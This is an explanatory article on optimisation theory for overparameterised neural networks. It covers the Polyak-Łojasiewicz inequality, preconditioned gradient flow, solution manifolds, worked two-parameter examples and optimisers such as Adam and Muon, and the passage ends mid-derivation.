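# The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition and the convergence of preconditioned gradient flow to manifolds of minimisers in overparameterised neural networks

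## Training a network as a flow through parameter space

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is the search for parameter values that make the network's outputs match a set of known examples. A network is overparameterised if it has more parameters than there are equations to satisfy when fitting the examples, and it then usually has infinitely many parameter settings that fit them exactly. Gradient methods, which repeatedly move the parameters downhill on an error function, reliably find such settings. Classical optimisation theory does not explain this because it relies on convexity, meaning that the error function is shaped like a single bowl, and a neural network's error function is not convex.

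Much of the modern explanation relies on the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, a condition from 1963 under which a function can be nearly flat only where it is nearly minimal. The other main element is the preconditioner, a matrix that multiplies the gradient before the parameters move. Widely used training algorithms such as Adam and Muon use something close to a preconditioner, which affects how fast training goes and which of the many exact solutions it reaches. The mathematics is simplest in continuous time, where a point moves smoothly through the space of all parameter settings as the network trains.

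### The training set as a system of equations

Collect the d parameters of a network into one vector θ. The training inputs stay fixed, so the outputs on them depend on θ alone. Stack those outputs into a vector F(θ) with n entries, and the target values into a vector y. Fitting the data exactly then means solving

F(θ) = y,

which is n scalar equations in d unknowns. Here n counts outputs, not examples: a network with ten outputs and 60,000 training images faces 600,000 equations. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, remarks that asking when such a system has a solution looks absurd in full generality, since polynomial equations alone are the core of a whole field, algebraic geometry. Yet simple gradient methods often fit nonlinear networks to arbitrary data. An exact fit goes by the name of interpolation.

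The squared loss turns the equations into a minimisation problem:

L(θ) = ½‖F(θ) − y‖².

This is half the sum of the squared errors. It equals zero exactly where θ solves the system, so whenever a solution exists, solving the equations and minimising the loss are the same task. (Belkin leaves out the ½, which doubles the loss and moves none of its minima.)

Classifiers and language models mostly train on cross-entropy rather than squared loss. Belkin points out that cross-entropy reaches zero only when the outputs are infinite. No finite θ is therefore an exact solution, and a minimisation method eventually leaves any ball of fixed radius. This makes squared loss the natural setting for a theory of exact fits, but results for squared loss do not carry over to cross-entropy without further work.

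### Jacobian, Hessian, tangent and normal

The Jacobian J is the n by d matrix of first derivatives of F. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as parameter j changes. Write r = F(θ) − y for the vector of errors. The chain rule gives the gradient of the loss as

∇L = Jᵀr.

Each row of J is the gradient of a single output, so ∇L is a sum of those rows, each weighted in proportion to the error in that output.

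The Hessian ∇²L is the d by d matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes curvature. For a direction v of length one, the number vᵀ(∇²L)v is the second derivative of the loss along the straight line through θ in that direction: positive where the line runs through a valley, zero where the loss is flat to second order, negative over a ridge. For squared loss the Hessian has two parts,

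∇²L = JᵀJ + Σᵢ rᵢ∇²Fᵢ.

In linear regression, where F(θ) = Xθ for a fixed data matrix X, the second part vanishes and the Hessian is XᵀX everywhere. In a neural network the second part is usually nonzero, but it shrinks as the errors shrink and vanishes at an exact solution, where the Hessian is JᵀJ.

The exact solutions of an overparameterised network tend to form a surface in parameter space. A tangent direction at a point of a smooth surface is one in which one can set off while staying on the surface, and a normal direction is perpendicular to every tangent direction. A sphere in ordinary space has two independent tangent directions (north and east, say) and one normal direction (up). More generally, a k-dimensional surface in a d-dimensional parameter space has k independent tangent directions and d − k independent normal ones at each point.

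### Gradient descent and its small-step limit

Gradient descent starts from some initial θ and repeats the update

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where η, the step size or learning rate, is a small positive number. Let each step take η units of time. As η shrinks towards zero, the broken line of steps approaches a smooth curve that solves

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

This is gradient flow. *Optimization* (2024), a chapter of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, derives it from gradient descent in this way. Numerical analysts would start from the flow instead and regard gradient descent as its Euler discretisation, the crudest numerical method for solving a differential equation.

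The attraction of the flow is that the loss can never rise. By the chain rule,

dL/dt = ∇L · dθ/dt = −‖∇L‖².

Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, derives the rate under the PL inequality directly from this identity, since a lower bound on the gradient gives a lower bound on how fast the loss falls. The errors satisfy dr/dt = J dθ/dt = −JJᵀr, where the n by n matrix K = JJᵀ is the tangent kernel. If the model is linear in its parameters, K is constant and the equation has an exact solution, in which the error along each eigenvector of K decays like e^(−λt), where λ is the eigenvalue. In a nonlinear network, K changes as θ moves, which causes most of the difficulty of the subject.

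Training takes finite steps, which can overshoot. On the one-parameter loss ½βθ², a gradient descent step with step size η multiplies θ by 1 − ηβ, so the iterates grow without limit once η exceeds 2/β. More generally, if no eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds β anywhere, every step with η below 2/β lowers the loss unless the gradient is already zero. But neural network training routinely violates the condition η < 2/β. *Optimization* cites experiments by Cohen and colleagues in which the largest Hessian eigenvalue climbed to about 2/η during training and stayed there while the loss kept improving. Gradient flow has no counterpart to this regime, so theorems about the flow apply to training only when the steps are small enough.

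In practice, training also computes each gradient from a random batch of examples rather than the whole training set, which adds noise. Belkin explains that the differences between batches, and so the noise, disappear as the loss on every example approaches zero. An underparameterised model cannot satisfy all the equations at once, so its gradients stay noisy.

### Linear and sublinear convergence

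In optimisation, convergence is called linear if the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step, which in continuous time means exponential decay. The name fits because the error falls along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Convergence is sublinear if it is slower, for instance if the error after N steps is proportional to 1/N.

Two hypothetical methods both start with an error of 1. The first removes 10% of the remaining error at each step, and the second has an error of 1/N after N steps.

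| Target error | Steps at 10% per step | Steps at rate 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 44 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 88 | 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | 132 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.00000001 | 175 | 100,000,000 |

The linear method needs about 22 steps for each further decimal digit of accuracy, however many digits it already has. The sublinear method needs nine times as many steps for each further digit as it took to get all the earlier ones. The sublinear method can still be more accurate early on, and in this comparison the 1/N method has the smaller error from the second step to the thirty-third.

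The speed of convergence depends on the shape of the loss near its minimum. Gradient flow on ½θ² from θ = 1 gives θ = e^(−t), so the loss at time 10 is about one billionth. On ¼θ⁴, which is much flatter near its minimum, the flow from the same point gives θ² = 1/(1 + 2t), and the loss at time 10 is still about 0.0006. Both functions are convex, so convexity alone does not guarantee exponential convergence. Chewi proves a bound proportional to 1/t for gradient flow on any convex loss with a minimiser, and an exponential bound under strong convexity, which requires a positive lower bound on the curvature in every direction. A loss with a surface of exact solutions cannot be strongly convex, because it is constant along that surface.

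### Preconditioning as a change of ruler

The direction of steepest descent depends on how the length of a step is measured. Gradient flow uses Euclidean length, under which a change of 0.1 has the same size in every parameter. Nothing about a neural network singles out this choice, since the same small change may affect the outputs far more in one weight than in another.

Gunasekar, Woodworth and Srebro (2020), in *Mirrorless Mirror Descent*, start from a general local ruler. A positive definite matrix H(θ), that is, a symmetric one with vᵀHv > 0 for every nonzero v, assigns to a tiny move dθ the length √(dθᵀH dθ). Over a short time dt, the best move trades progress on the loss against length, and so minimises

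∇L · dθ dt + ½ dθᵀH dθ.

Setting the derivative with respect to dθ to zero gives H dθ = −∇L dt. With P = H⁻¹ this becomes the preconditioned gradient flow,

dθ/dt = −P∇L(θ).

The preconditioner P is a positive definite matrix that may vary with θ or with time. If P is constant, the flow is ordinary gradient flow after the linear change of coordinates θ̃ = P^(−1/2)θ.

Consider the loss ½(θ₁² + 100θ₂²) at the point (1, 1). The negative gradient is (−1, −100), which points almost entirely along the second axis, although the minimum lies diagonally at (0, 0). Measuring distance so that movement along the second axis counts as ten times longer corresponds to a diagonal P with entries 1 and 1/100. The preconditioned direction is then (−1, −1), which points straight at the minimum.

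A positive definite preconditioner P changes the path of the flow and the speed along it. The loss still decreases wherever the gradient is nonzero, because dL/dt = −∇LᵀP∇L is negative there. The stationary points are also unchanged, because P∇L vanishes only where ∇L does.

### How closely real optimisers fit the form

Natural gradient descent measures distance in parameter space using the Fisher information matrix, which captures how much a small parameter change alters the probability distribution that the model represents. Gunasekar and colleagues identify the algorithm as the Euler discretisation of the gradient flow under this metric. On a finite training set, the Fisher matrix of an overparameterised network typically has no inverse, so practitioners add a small multiple of the identity or use a pseudo-inverse. For squared loss, natural gradient descent coincides with the Gauss-Newton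 method, whose preconditioner comes from JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of the network outputs with respect to the parameters. *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (2026) shows that a Gauss-Newton flow in parameter space amounts to steepest descent with distances measured between network outputs.

Adam is only approximately a preconditioned gradient flow. It keeps a running average m of past gradients and a running average v of their squares, and it moves each parameter by −ηm/√v. The factor 1/√v acts as a diagonal preconditioner, but it depends on past gradients, and it multiplies m where the flow has the current gradient. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) explains what must be removed from Adam to obtain a memoryless flow. If the averaging constants stay fixed while the step size shrinks, all the gradients that still carry weight in the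 averages come from nearly the same point, so m approaches ∇L and √v approaches its absolute value, entry by entry. The limit is dθ/dt = −sign(∇L), in which every parameter moves at the same constant speed. This can be written as −P∇L with diagonal entries 1/|∂L/∂θᵢ|, but those entries grow without bound as the gradient vanishes, so a theorem that assumes a bounded P does not cover it.

Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, has a similar problem in matrix form. It accumulates gradients into a momentum matrix M and moves the weights along −M(MᵀM)^(−1/2). This keeps the singular vectors of M, the perpendicular directions along which M stretches its inputs, and sets the nonzero singular values, which are the stretch factors, to one. *PRISM* (2026) interprets (MᵀM)^(−1/2) as a preconditioner, again determined by past gradients. The update jumps when a singular value reaches zero. According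 to *Move on Muon* (2026), the continuous-time limit is therefore a differential inclusion, which permits a set of velocities at some points, rather than an ordinary differential equation.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Continuous-Time Analysis of Smoothed Matrix-Polar Spectral Gradient Flows*, make the update smooth by replacing MᵀM with MᵀM + εI for a small positive ε. They do not present their flow as an exact equivalent of Muon with finite steps. The flow also differs from common practice, because a network "trained with Muon" usually follows two different update rules at once. PyTorch's *Muon* documentation restricts the method to the weight matrices of hidden layers and recommends a standard optimiser such as AdamW, a variant of Adam, for biases and embeddings.

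The poor fit has a geometric cause. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, find that without its running averages, Adam is steepest descent under the norm that measures a step by its largest absolute entry. The Muon-type update is steepest descent under the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. Neither norm has the form √(dθᵀH dθ), so neither corresponds to a matrix P that one could write down before seeing the gradient.

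### A two-parameter network

The smallest useful example has two parameters, a and b, and computes f(x) = abx. It can be thought of as a chain of two one-neuron layers without any nonlinearity between them. Train it on a single example, x = 1 with target y = 1. Then d = 2, n = 1, F(a, b) = ab, and

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)², with ∇L = (ab − 1)(b, a).

The network is linear in x but not in its parameters, and the loss is not convex. More than one choice of parameters fits the example exactly, including a = b = 1 and a = 2, b = ½.

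For this network and any larger one, the first question is whether the flow reaches a minimiser at all. A falling loss does not guarantee that it does. Chewi shows that some point on the path up to time t has a gradient no larger than √((L(θ₀) − L*)/t), where θ₀ is the starting point and L* the lowest possible loss, but the gradient can also be small near a saddle or a poor local minimum. If the flow does reach a minimiser, the second question is how fast it gets there and how the preconditioner P affects the rate. Since many parameter settings fit the data equally well, the third question is which one the flow reaches from a given start, and whether that depends on P.

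## Why the exact solutions form continuous surfaces

The two-parameter network fits its example whenever ab = 1, an equation whose solutions form a curve. Larger networks have whole surfaces of solutions, for much the same reason that one linear equation in two unknowns has a line of solutions. With d unknowns, n independent linear equations leave d − n of them free, so the solutions form a flat surface of dimension d − n. The preimage theorem of differential geometry extends this count to nonlinear equations, whose solution surfaces may be curved.

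### The preimage theorem

Suppose F is smooth and J has rank n at every solution of F(θ) = y, meaning that its n rows are linearly independent there. Then the solutions, if there are any, form a smooth manifold of dimension d − n. The proof works near one solution θ* at a time.

1. Since J has rank n at θ*, some n of its columns are linearly independent. Let u stand for the n parameters that belong to those columns and v for the other d − n.
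2. The n by n block of J that belongs to u has an inverse. To first order, exactly one small change in u cancels the effect on the outputs of a given small change in v.
3. The implicit function theorem makes this exact. For each v close to its value at θ*, exactly one nearby u solves the equations, and it depends smoothly on v.
4. Near θ*, the solution set is therefore the graph of a smooth function of d − n free variables. The same holds around every other solution, and the patches together make up the manifold.

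For ab = 1 the Jacobian is (b, a). It vanishes only at the origin, which is not a solution, so the theorem applies and the solution set has dimension 2 − 1 = 1. Taking a as the free variable gives b = 1/a.

A move w along the surface leaves the outputs unchanged to first order, so Jw = 0. The tangent directions are exactly the null space of J, and the normal directions are the combinations of its rows. The gradient Jᵀr is also a combination of rows of J, so it is nearly perpendicular to the surface at points close to it. Musat (2025) proves in *The Geometry of Grokking* that the cosine of the angle between the gradient and a tangent direction at the nearest solution is at most proportional to the distance from the surface.

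The Hessian at a solution is JᵀJ, and wᵀJᵀJw = ‖Jw‖². This is zero when the direction w is tangent to the solution surface and positive when w is normal to it, so the Hessian has d − n zero eigenvalues and n positive ones. A smooth surface of minima with positive curvature in every normal direction has the Morse-Bott property, which is closely related to the PL inequality.

### Cooper's theorem

Nobody can check the rank of J at every solution of a real training problem. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, avoids this check by allowing an arbitrarily small change to the labels. (A journal published the paper in 2021 as *Global Minima of Overparameterized Neural Networks*.) The theorem covers any architecture whose outputs depend smoothly on its parameters, if the training inputs are distinct and d exceeds n. After such a change, if one is needed, the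 set of zero-loss parameters is either empty or a smooth manifold of dimension d − n.

The proof uses Sard's theorem, which implies that the network's outputs at parameters where J has rank below n form a set of measure zero in the n-dimensional space of possible labels. A label vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore lies outside this set with probability one, and the preimage theorem applies. Musat uses the same argument and specifies that F needs d − n + 1 continuous derivatives.

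Actual labels are not random draws of this kind. Classification labels are usually exact zeros and ones, and Sard's theorem does not rule out that a particular label vector is exceptional.

The theorem also allows the solution set to be empty. For example, a network whose outputs are never negative cannot fit a negative label. Cooper proves that solutions exist for feedforward networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples. The activation function must be infinitely differentiable, zero for negative inputs and increasing for positive ones. A ReLU with its corner smoothed can meet these conditions, but ReLU itself, tanh and the sigmoid do not.

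The construction projects the inputs onto a line along which they stay distinct, then places each hidden neuron's threshold just below a different example. The first neuron is active on every example, the second on all but the first example, and so on. The matrix of hidden activations is then triangular with a nonzero diagonal, so it is invertible, and for any labels there are output weights that fit them exactly.

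For 60,000 training images, this takes a final hidden layer of 60,000 neurons. Cooper (2020) writes in *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* that networks with more neurons in every layer than training examples are wider than those used in practice. For networks of realistic width, the main evidence that exact solutions exist is that training gets very close to an exact fit.

### A worked parameter count

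In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) trained a small fully connected network on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They compressed each image to 256 numbers. The network has three hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons each, followed by ten outputs. Each neuron has one weight per input and one bias.

| Layer | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden | 128 × (256 + 1) | 32,896 |
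| Second hidden | 128 × (128 + 1) | 16,512 |
| Third hidden | 128 × (128 + 1) | 16,512 |
| Output | 10 × (128 + 1) | 1,290 |
| Total | | 67,210 |

Training on 1,000 images imposes 10,000 equations, so with a smooth activation function Cooper's theorem would give a solution set of dimension 57,210. At 6,721 images, the number of equations equals the number of parameters. On all 60,000 images, the equations outnumber the parameters by about nine to one, so the network is not overparameterised, even though it has more parameters than images. It still fitted them very well, though only approximately, with a mean squared error below 0.0001.

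Flat directions remain even when there are many more equations than parameters, because the equations are far from independent. Lanzillotta and Hofmann took 10,000 of the images, which impose 100,000 equations on the 67,210 parameters, and looked for changes to a single layer that had no first-order effect on any output. In well-trained networks, such changes made up between 16% and 64% of the dimensions of the second and third hidden layers. Much of this comes from ReLU neurons that output zero on many images. A small change to such a neuron's incoming weights leaves its output at zero on those images, so they don't constrain the weights.

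A more general form of the preimage theorem does not require J to have rank n. *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* (2023) notes that if J has the same rank r throughout a neighbourhood of the solution set, the set is a smooth manifold of dimension d − r.

### Surfaces that come from symmetry

If we add a second example, x = 2 with target 2, to the two-parameter network, then d = n = 2 and there are no spare parameters, yet every point of ab = 1 still fits both examples. The network's function depends only on the product ab, so replacing (a, b) by (ca, b/c) doesn't change its output on any input. If the second target were 2.1, there would be no exact solution. Symmetry can therefore produce a surface of exact solutions without spare parameters, but only for targets the network can fit.

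*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the transformations that leave a network's function unchanged. In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels the effect. This gives one flat direction per hidden neuron. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their weights, also leaves the function unchanged. These permutations are discrete, so they produce separate copies of a solution (128 factorial for a layer of 128 neurons with distinct weights) but no flat directions. Tanh networks have another discrete symmetry, since flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged.

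Some architectures have much larger continuous symmetries. In a linear network with two weight matrices, replacing W₁ with gW₁ and W₂ with W₂g⁻¹ leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged for any invertible matrix g. Each attention head in a transformer has this symmetry twice, once between the query and key matrices and once between the value and output matrices. For a head of dimension 64, these symmetries give 2 × 64² = 8,192 flat directions.

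Symmetry directions lie in the null space of J, so they are already counted in the d − n dimensions. In the MNIST network trained on 1,000 images, rescaling accounts for at most 384 of the 57,210 dimensions, one for each hidden neuron, so nearly all the dimensions come from spare parameters.

### The curve ab = 1

The solution set of the two-parameter network has two branches:

```
              b
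              | *
              | *
              |  *
              |   *
              |     *
              |           *
--------------+-------------- a
  *           |
        *     |
          *   |
           *  |
            * |
            * |
```

Rescaling with c > 0 moves a point along its branch, and flipping both signs takes it to the other branch. Any path between the branches has to cross a = 0, where the network outputs zero and the loss is ½. Adding a second hidden neuron removes this barrier. The equation becomes a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 1, and the path a₁ = b₁ = cos t, a₂ = b₂ = sin t satisfies it for every t. This path goes from a₁ = b₁ = 1 at t = 0 to a₁ = b₁ = −1 at t = π, with zero loss throughout. Zhao and colleagues cite a similar result for tanh networks, in which one extra neuron per layer joins the permuted copies of a minimal solution into one connected manifold.

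With J = (b, a) and ab = 1, the Hessian JᵀJ at a solution has rows (b², 1) and (1, a²). The vector (a, −b) is tangent to the branch, because it is the velocity of the point (ca, b/c) at c = 1, and the Hessian maps it to zero. The Hessian maps the normal vector (b, a) to (a² + b²)(b, a), so its eigenvalues are 0 along the branch and a² + b² across it.

The valley's walls get steeper farther out, with the curvature across it rising from 2 at (1, 1) to 100.01 at (10, 0.1). *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same curve to separate minimisers that are stable under gradient descent from unstable ones. With a step size of 0.1, solutions are unstable where a² + b² exceeds 20.

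### Why the loss is not convex near a solution

*Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) shows that if the solution set is curved, the loss is not convex even close to its minima. Classical convex theory therefore does not apply even once training gets near them. If a function is convex on a ball, its minimisers in that ball form a convex set, so the straight segment between any two of them consists of minimisers. A curved surface does not contain all such segments. For example, (2, ½) and (½, 2) both solve ab = 1, but halfway between them ab is about 1.56 and the loss is about 0.16. Bringing the two points closer together along the curve shrinks the loss at the midpoint without making it zero.

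Liu, Zhu and Belkin also give an argument from the Hessian, JᵀJ + Σᵢ rᵢ∇²Fᵢ. For a single equation, n = 1, and a solution where J is not zero, the error r takes both positive and negative values arbitrarily close to the solution, which reverses the sign of the second term. The first term has rank one, so it can offset negative curvature in only one direction. If ∇²F has rank greater than one, the Hessian therefore has a negative eigenvalue on at least one side of the surface. For the two-parameter network, the determinant of the Hessian is (1 − ab)(3ab − 1), which is negative wherever ab is greater than 1, so convexity fails on the side of each branch that faces away from the origin.

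Their Proposition 2 covers any number of equations. If J is not zero at a solution and at least one of the matrices ∇²Fᵢ there has rank greater than 2n, then the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of that solution. The two-parameter network narrowly misses the rank condition, since n = 1 and its ∇²F has rank 2, so only the single-equation argument covers it. A d by d matrix cannot have rank above d, so the proposition can apply only if d exceeds 2n. For the MNIST network that means at most 3,360 images. The geometric argument has no such limit and applies wherever the surface is curved.

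Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, found an abrupt change of this kind in a shallow ReLU network that learns to imitate another of the same form. When both networks have the same number of neurons, the expected loss over random inputs is strongly convex around its global minima. If the learning network has even one more neuron, the loss is not even locally convex around them.

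A surface can still be straight in most directions. In narrower MNIST networks with 64 neurons per layer, Lanzillotta and Hofmann constructed flat pieces that accounted for about 94.5% of the null space of J, and adding the rescaling directions left at most 1.23% unexplained. For at least 90% of directions along the flat pieces, they could guarantee nearly constant outputs over distances at least a hundred times greater than in generic directions. But rescaling generally produces curved directions, and a single curved direction makes the surface non-convex.

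### Crossings, excess rank and corners

If the target of the two-parameter network is 0 instead of 1, the solution set ab = 0 consists of the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. J is zero there, and the set has no single tangent line. Only the target 0 has this defect, as Sard's theorem leads one to expect, but training can also be slow for targets near 0. For a target of 0.0001, the solution set is a smooth pair of branches, but at the points closest to the origin the loss has a curvature of only 0.0002 across the valley. Gradient flow converges very slowly near such points, so a solution set can satisfy the preimage theorem and still be poor for training.

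Points where J loses rank should be rare. Liu and colleagues estimate by counting that they form a set of dimension n − 1, whose image under F has too low a dimension to contain a typical label vector. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) proves, for a broad class of architectures, that J has full row rank outside a set of measure zero in parameter space. This result doesn't rule out rank loss on the solution set, which usually has measure zero too and could lie entirely inside the exceptional set. The rank of J also depends on the data. Two copies of the same input give J two identical rows at every θ, and according to *Zero loss guarantees and explicit minimizers for generic overparametrized Deep Learning networks* (2025), rank loss may be more common than expected when the matrix of training inputs is rank-deficient.

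Singular points arise more systematically in factorised models. Suppose a model must produce a target matrix Y as a product BA, where the inner dimension k limits the rank of the product. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) studies this problem because a popular method of fine-tuning large models trains such a product. If Y has rank k, any solution can be turned into any other by inserting exactly one invertible matrix g and its inverse between the factors, and the solution set is smooth with dimension k². Singular solutions can appear when Y has lower rank.

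Take two-by-two matrices and let Y have a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. One solution of BA = Y is B = A = Y. No small change to either factor alters the bottom right entry of BA to first order, so J has rank 3 instead of the full rank of 4. Another solution is B = Y with A equal to the identity, and there J has full rank. The squared weights sum to 2 at the singular solution and 3 at the regular one, so the singular solution has the smaller norm. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) notes the same pattern in diagonal linear networks and in matrix sensing, where a factorised matrix has to match a set of linear measurements. Removing a negligible set of points leaves a smooth manifold, but the removed points may include the low-rank or sparse solutions that minimise the norm. A training method that favours small weights can therefore move towards points that a statement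 about "almost every" parameter setting does not cover.

ReLU networks violate the smoothness assumption. For example, fitting f(x) = max(ax, 0) + bx to the single example x = 1 with target y requires b = y − max(a, 0). The solutions form a horizontal line for negative a and a line of slope −1 for positive a, with a corner at a = 0. This corner exists for every y, so changing the label does not remove it, even though, as Musat points out, the set where a ReLU network is not smooth has measure zero.

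The parameter space of a ReLU network divides into regions, and within a region each training example activates a fixed set of neurons. F is a polynomial inside a region, so the preimage theorem applies there if J has full rank. The solution set consists of smooth pieces that can meet at corners and may differ in dimension. For example, max(a, 0)·b = 0 holds on the entire half-plane where a is negative or zero, but only on the line b = 0 where a is positive.

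## The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality and why it gives linear convergence

Gradient flow lowers the loss at the rate ‖∇L‖², so it slows down wherever the gradient is small. The gradient has to shrink near a minimum, and the speed of convergence depends on how small it gets relative to the loss that remains. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality sets a lower limit. If L* is the lowest value of the loss, the inequality requires a positive number μ, the PL constant, such that

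½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μ(L(θ) − L*)

at every θ. Wherever the gradient vanishes, the loss must then equal L*, which rules out saddles and poor local minima. The inequality allows many minimisers, and it allows the loss to be non-convex.

For the one-parameter loss ½λθ², the two sides of the PL inequality are equal when μ = λ, so the PL constant is a kind of curvature. For ¼θ⁴, the left side is 2θ² times the loss. That factor tends to zero at the minimum, so no positive μ satisfies the inequality near it.

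Linear regression with more parameters than equations satisfies the inequality, although its loss is constant along a flat surface of solutions. If θ* is an exact solution, the error r = X(θ − θ*) is a combination of the columns of X. For such vectors ‖Xᵀr‖² ≥ μ‖r‖², where μ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of XᵀX, and this is the PL inequality.

### Three papers from 1963 and a name from 2016

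Polyak published the inequality in Russian in 1963, as a condition under which gradient descent converges linearly. That year Łojasiewicz, writing in French, showed that every real-analytic function satisfies a similar inequality near each of its critical points, although the power of L − L* may differ. Leżański, in a German paper also from 1963, used such a condition for gradient methods in Banach spaces, which can be infinite-dimensional. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026), in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, credit Jérôme Bolte with pointing out Leżański's paper.

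The exponent relating L − L* to the gradient norm determines how fast gradient descent converges. Suppose that L − L* is at most a constant times ‖∇L‖^α, so that α = 2 is the PL inequality. *Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds under α-Polyak-Lojasiewicz Conditions* (2026) shows that for 1 ≤ α < 2, gradient descent reaches a loss within ε of the minimum in a number of steps proportional to ε^(−(2−α)/α). No deterministic method that uses only gradients can improve on this rate for the whole class. The loss ¼θ⁴ has α = 4/3, so the number of steps grows like 1/√ε instead of the log(1/ε) that the PL inequality gives.

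The name "PL" comes from Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*. They were looking for the assumption that gives the simplest proof of linear convergence for least squares. They first called it "strong invexity", after invex functions, whose stationary points are all global minima, but that term already had another meaning. They showed that the PL inequality is weaker than the main conditions proposed over the previous 25 years. One of their examples is x² + 3 sin²x, which satisfies the inequality but is not convex, since its second derivative is −4 at π/2.

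Their 2026 retrospective adds a two-parameter example they call the "toilet flush", where gradient descent converges linearly to the solution even though the negative gradient can point away from it.

### The rate for the flow and for finite steps

Under gradient flow, the proof takes three lines:

1. By the chain rule, dL/dt = −‖∇L‖².
2. By the PL inequality, −‖∇L‖² ≤ −2μ(L − L*).
3. Hence L(t) − L* ≤ e^(−2μt)(L(0) − L*).

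The third line follows because the derivative of e^(2μt)(L − L*) is never positive. Conversely, if the third line holds from every starting point, its two sides are equal at t = 0, so the left side must fall at least as fast as the right side there. Comparing their slopes gives the PL inequality, ‖∇L‖² ≥ 2μ(L − L*). For gradient descent, Karimi and colleagues cite a similar result, a 2023 theorem by Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani.

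A finite step can overshoot, so gradient descent needs one more assumption. Let ℓ be a Lipschitz constant of the gradient, meaning that ‖∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ′)‖ ≤ ℓ‖θ − θ′‖ for any two points. The loss then lies below a parabola of curvature ℓ that touches it at the current point. For a step of size 1/ℓ this gives

L(θ − ∇L/ℓ) ≤ L(θ) − ‖∇L‖²/(2ℓ) ≤ L(θ) − (μ/ℓ)(L(θ) − L*).

Each step therefore multiplies L − L* by at most 1 − μ/ℓ. Reducing L − L* to a fraction ε of its initial value takes at most about (ℓ/μ) log(1/ε) steps. The ratio ℓ/μ is called the condition number.

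According to the retrospective, Vaswani, Bach and Schmidt showed in 2019 that stochastic gradient descent also converges linearly under the PL inequality if the noise from random batches disappears at the solution, as it does when the model fits the training data exactly.

Linear convergence can still be too slow to be useful. When Karimi and colleagues presented their work in 2015, Francis Bach objected that μ may be so small that, for any reasonable number of steps, the linear guarantee is worse than a sublinear one. With a condition number of one million, the theorem guarantees only that L − L* halves within about 693,000 steps. Proving that μ is positive is therefore of little use for estimating training time unless we also know roughly how large μ is.

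### Why the flow stops at a single point

Exponential decay of the loss does not by itself show that the parameters converge. When the minimisers form a surface, the flow might in principle keep moving along the surface while the loss goes to zero. *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, by Rebjock and Boumal, points to pathological functions on which gradient descent approaches a continuum of points without converging to any of them.

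The PL inequality excludes this by limiting the length of the path. Since the speed of the flow is ‖∇L‖, the length is the integral of ‖∇L‖ over time. Differentiating the square root of L − L* gives

d/dt √(L − L*) = −‖∇L‖²/(2√(L − L*)) ≤ −√(μ/2) ‖∇L‖,

where the last step uses the PL inequality in the form ‖∇L‖ ≥ √(2μ(L − L*)). The square root starts at √(L₀ − L*), where L₀ is the starting loss, and it cannot fall below zero. The total length is therefore at most √(2(L₀ − L*)/μ). When an exact fit is possible, L* = 0 and the bound is

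√(2L₀/μ).

The same bound applies from any later time t, with L(t) in place of L₀, so the remaining path length is at most e^(−μt)√(2L₀/μ). All later positions lie within this distance of the current one. Since the distance shrinks to zero, the flow converges to a single point, where the gradient vanishes. The parameters approach this point at the exponential rate μ, and the bound on the loss decays at twice that rate.

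For gradient descent with step 1/ℓ, a similar calculation bounds the total length of the steps by twice the length bound for the flow. Polyak proved in 1963 that the iterates converge linearly to a particular solution. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents a theorem of this kind and notes that the PL inequality does not make that solution unique.

The path can be longer than the distance D from the start to the nearest minimiser. The Lipschitz condition gives L₀ − L* ≤ ½ℓD², so the path's length is at most √(ℓ/μ) D. In *Path Length Bounds for Gradient Descent and Flow*, Gupta, Balakrishnan and Ramdas (2019) prove that the worst-case ratio of path length to D in d dimensions grows at least as fast as the smaller of √d and (ℓ/μ)^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. For quadratic losses, the worst-case ratio grows only like the smaller of √d and √log(ℓ/μ).

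### A ball around the starting point is enough

Because of the length bound, the PL inequality only has to hold in a large enough ball around the starting point. Suppose that ½‖∇L‖² ≥ μL holds in the ball of radius R, and that √(2L₀/μ) < R. The flow would have to travel at least a distance R to leave the ball, but while it stays inside, by the calculation above, its path is shorter than R. It therefore never leaves, and it converges exponentially to a point of zero loss inside the ball.

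The inequality inside the ball, with zero in place of L*, is enough to prove that an exact solution exists, so this does not have to be assumed. For a neural network, a positive lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel JJᵀ gives a suitable μ wherever the bound holds.

### The two-parameter network from (2, 0)

The loss ½(ab − 1)² has the squared gradient (ab − 1)²(a² + b²), so

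½‖∇L‖² = (a² + b²)L.

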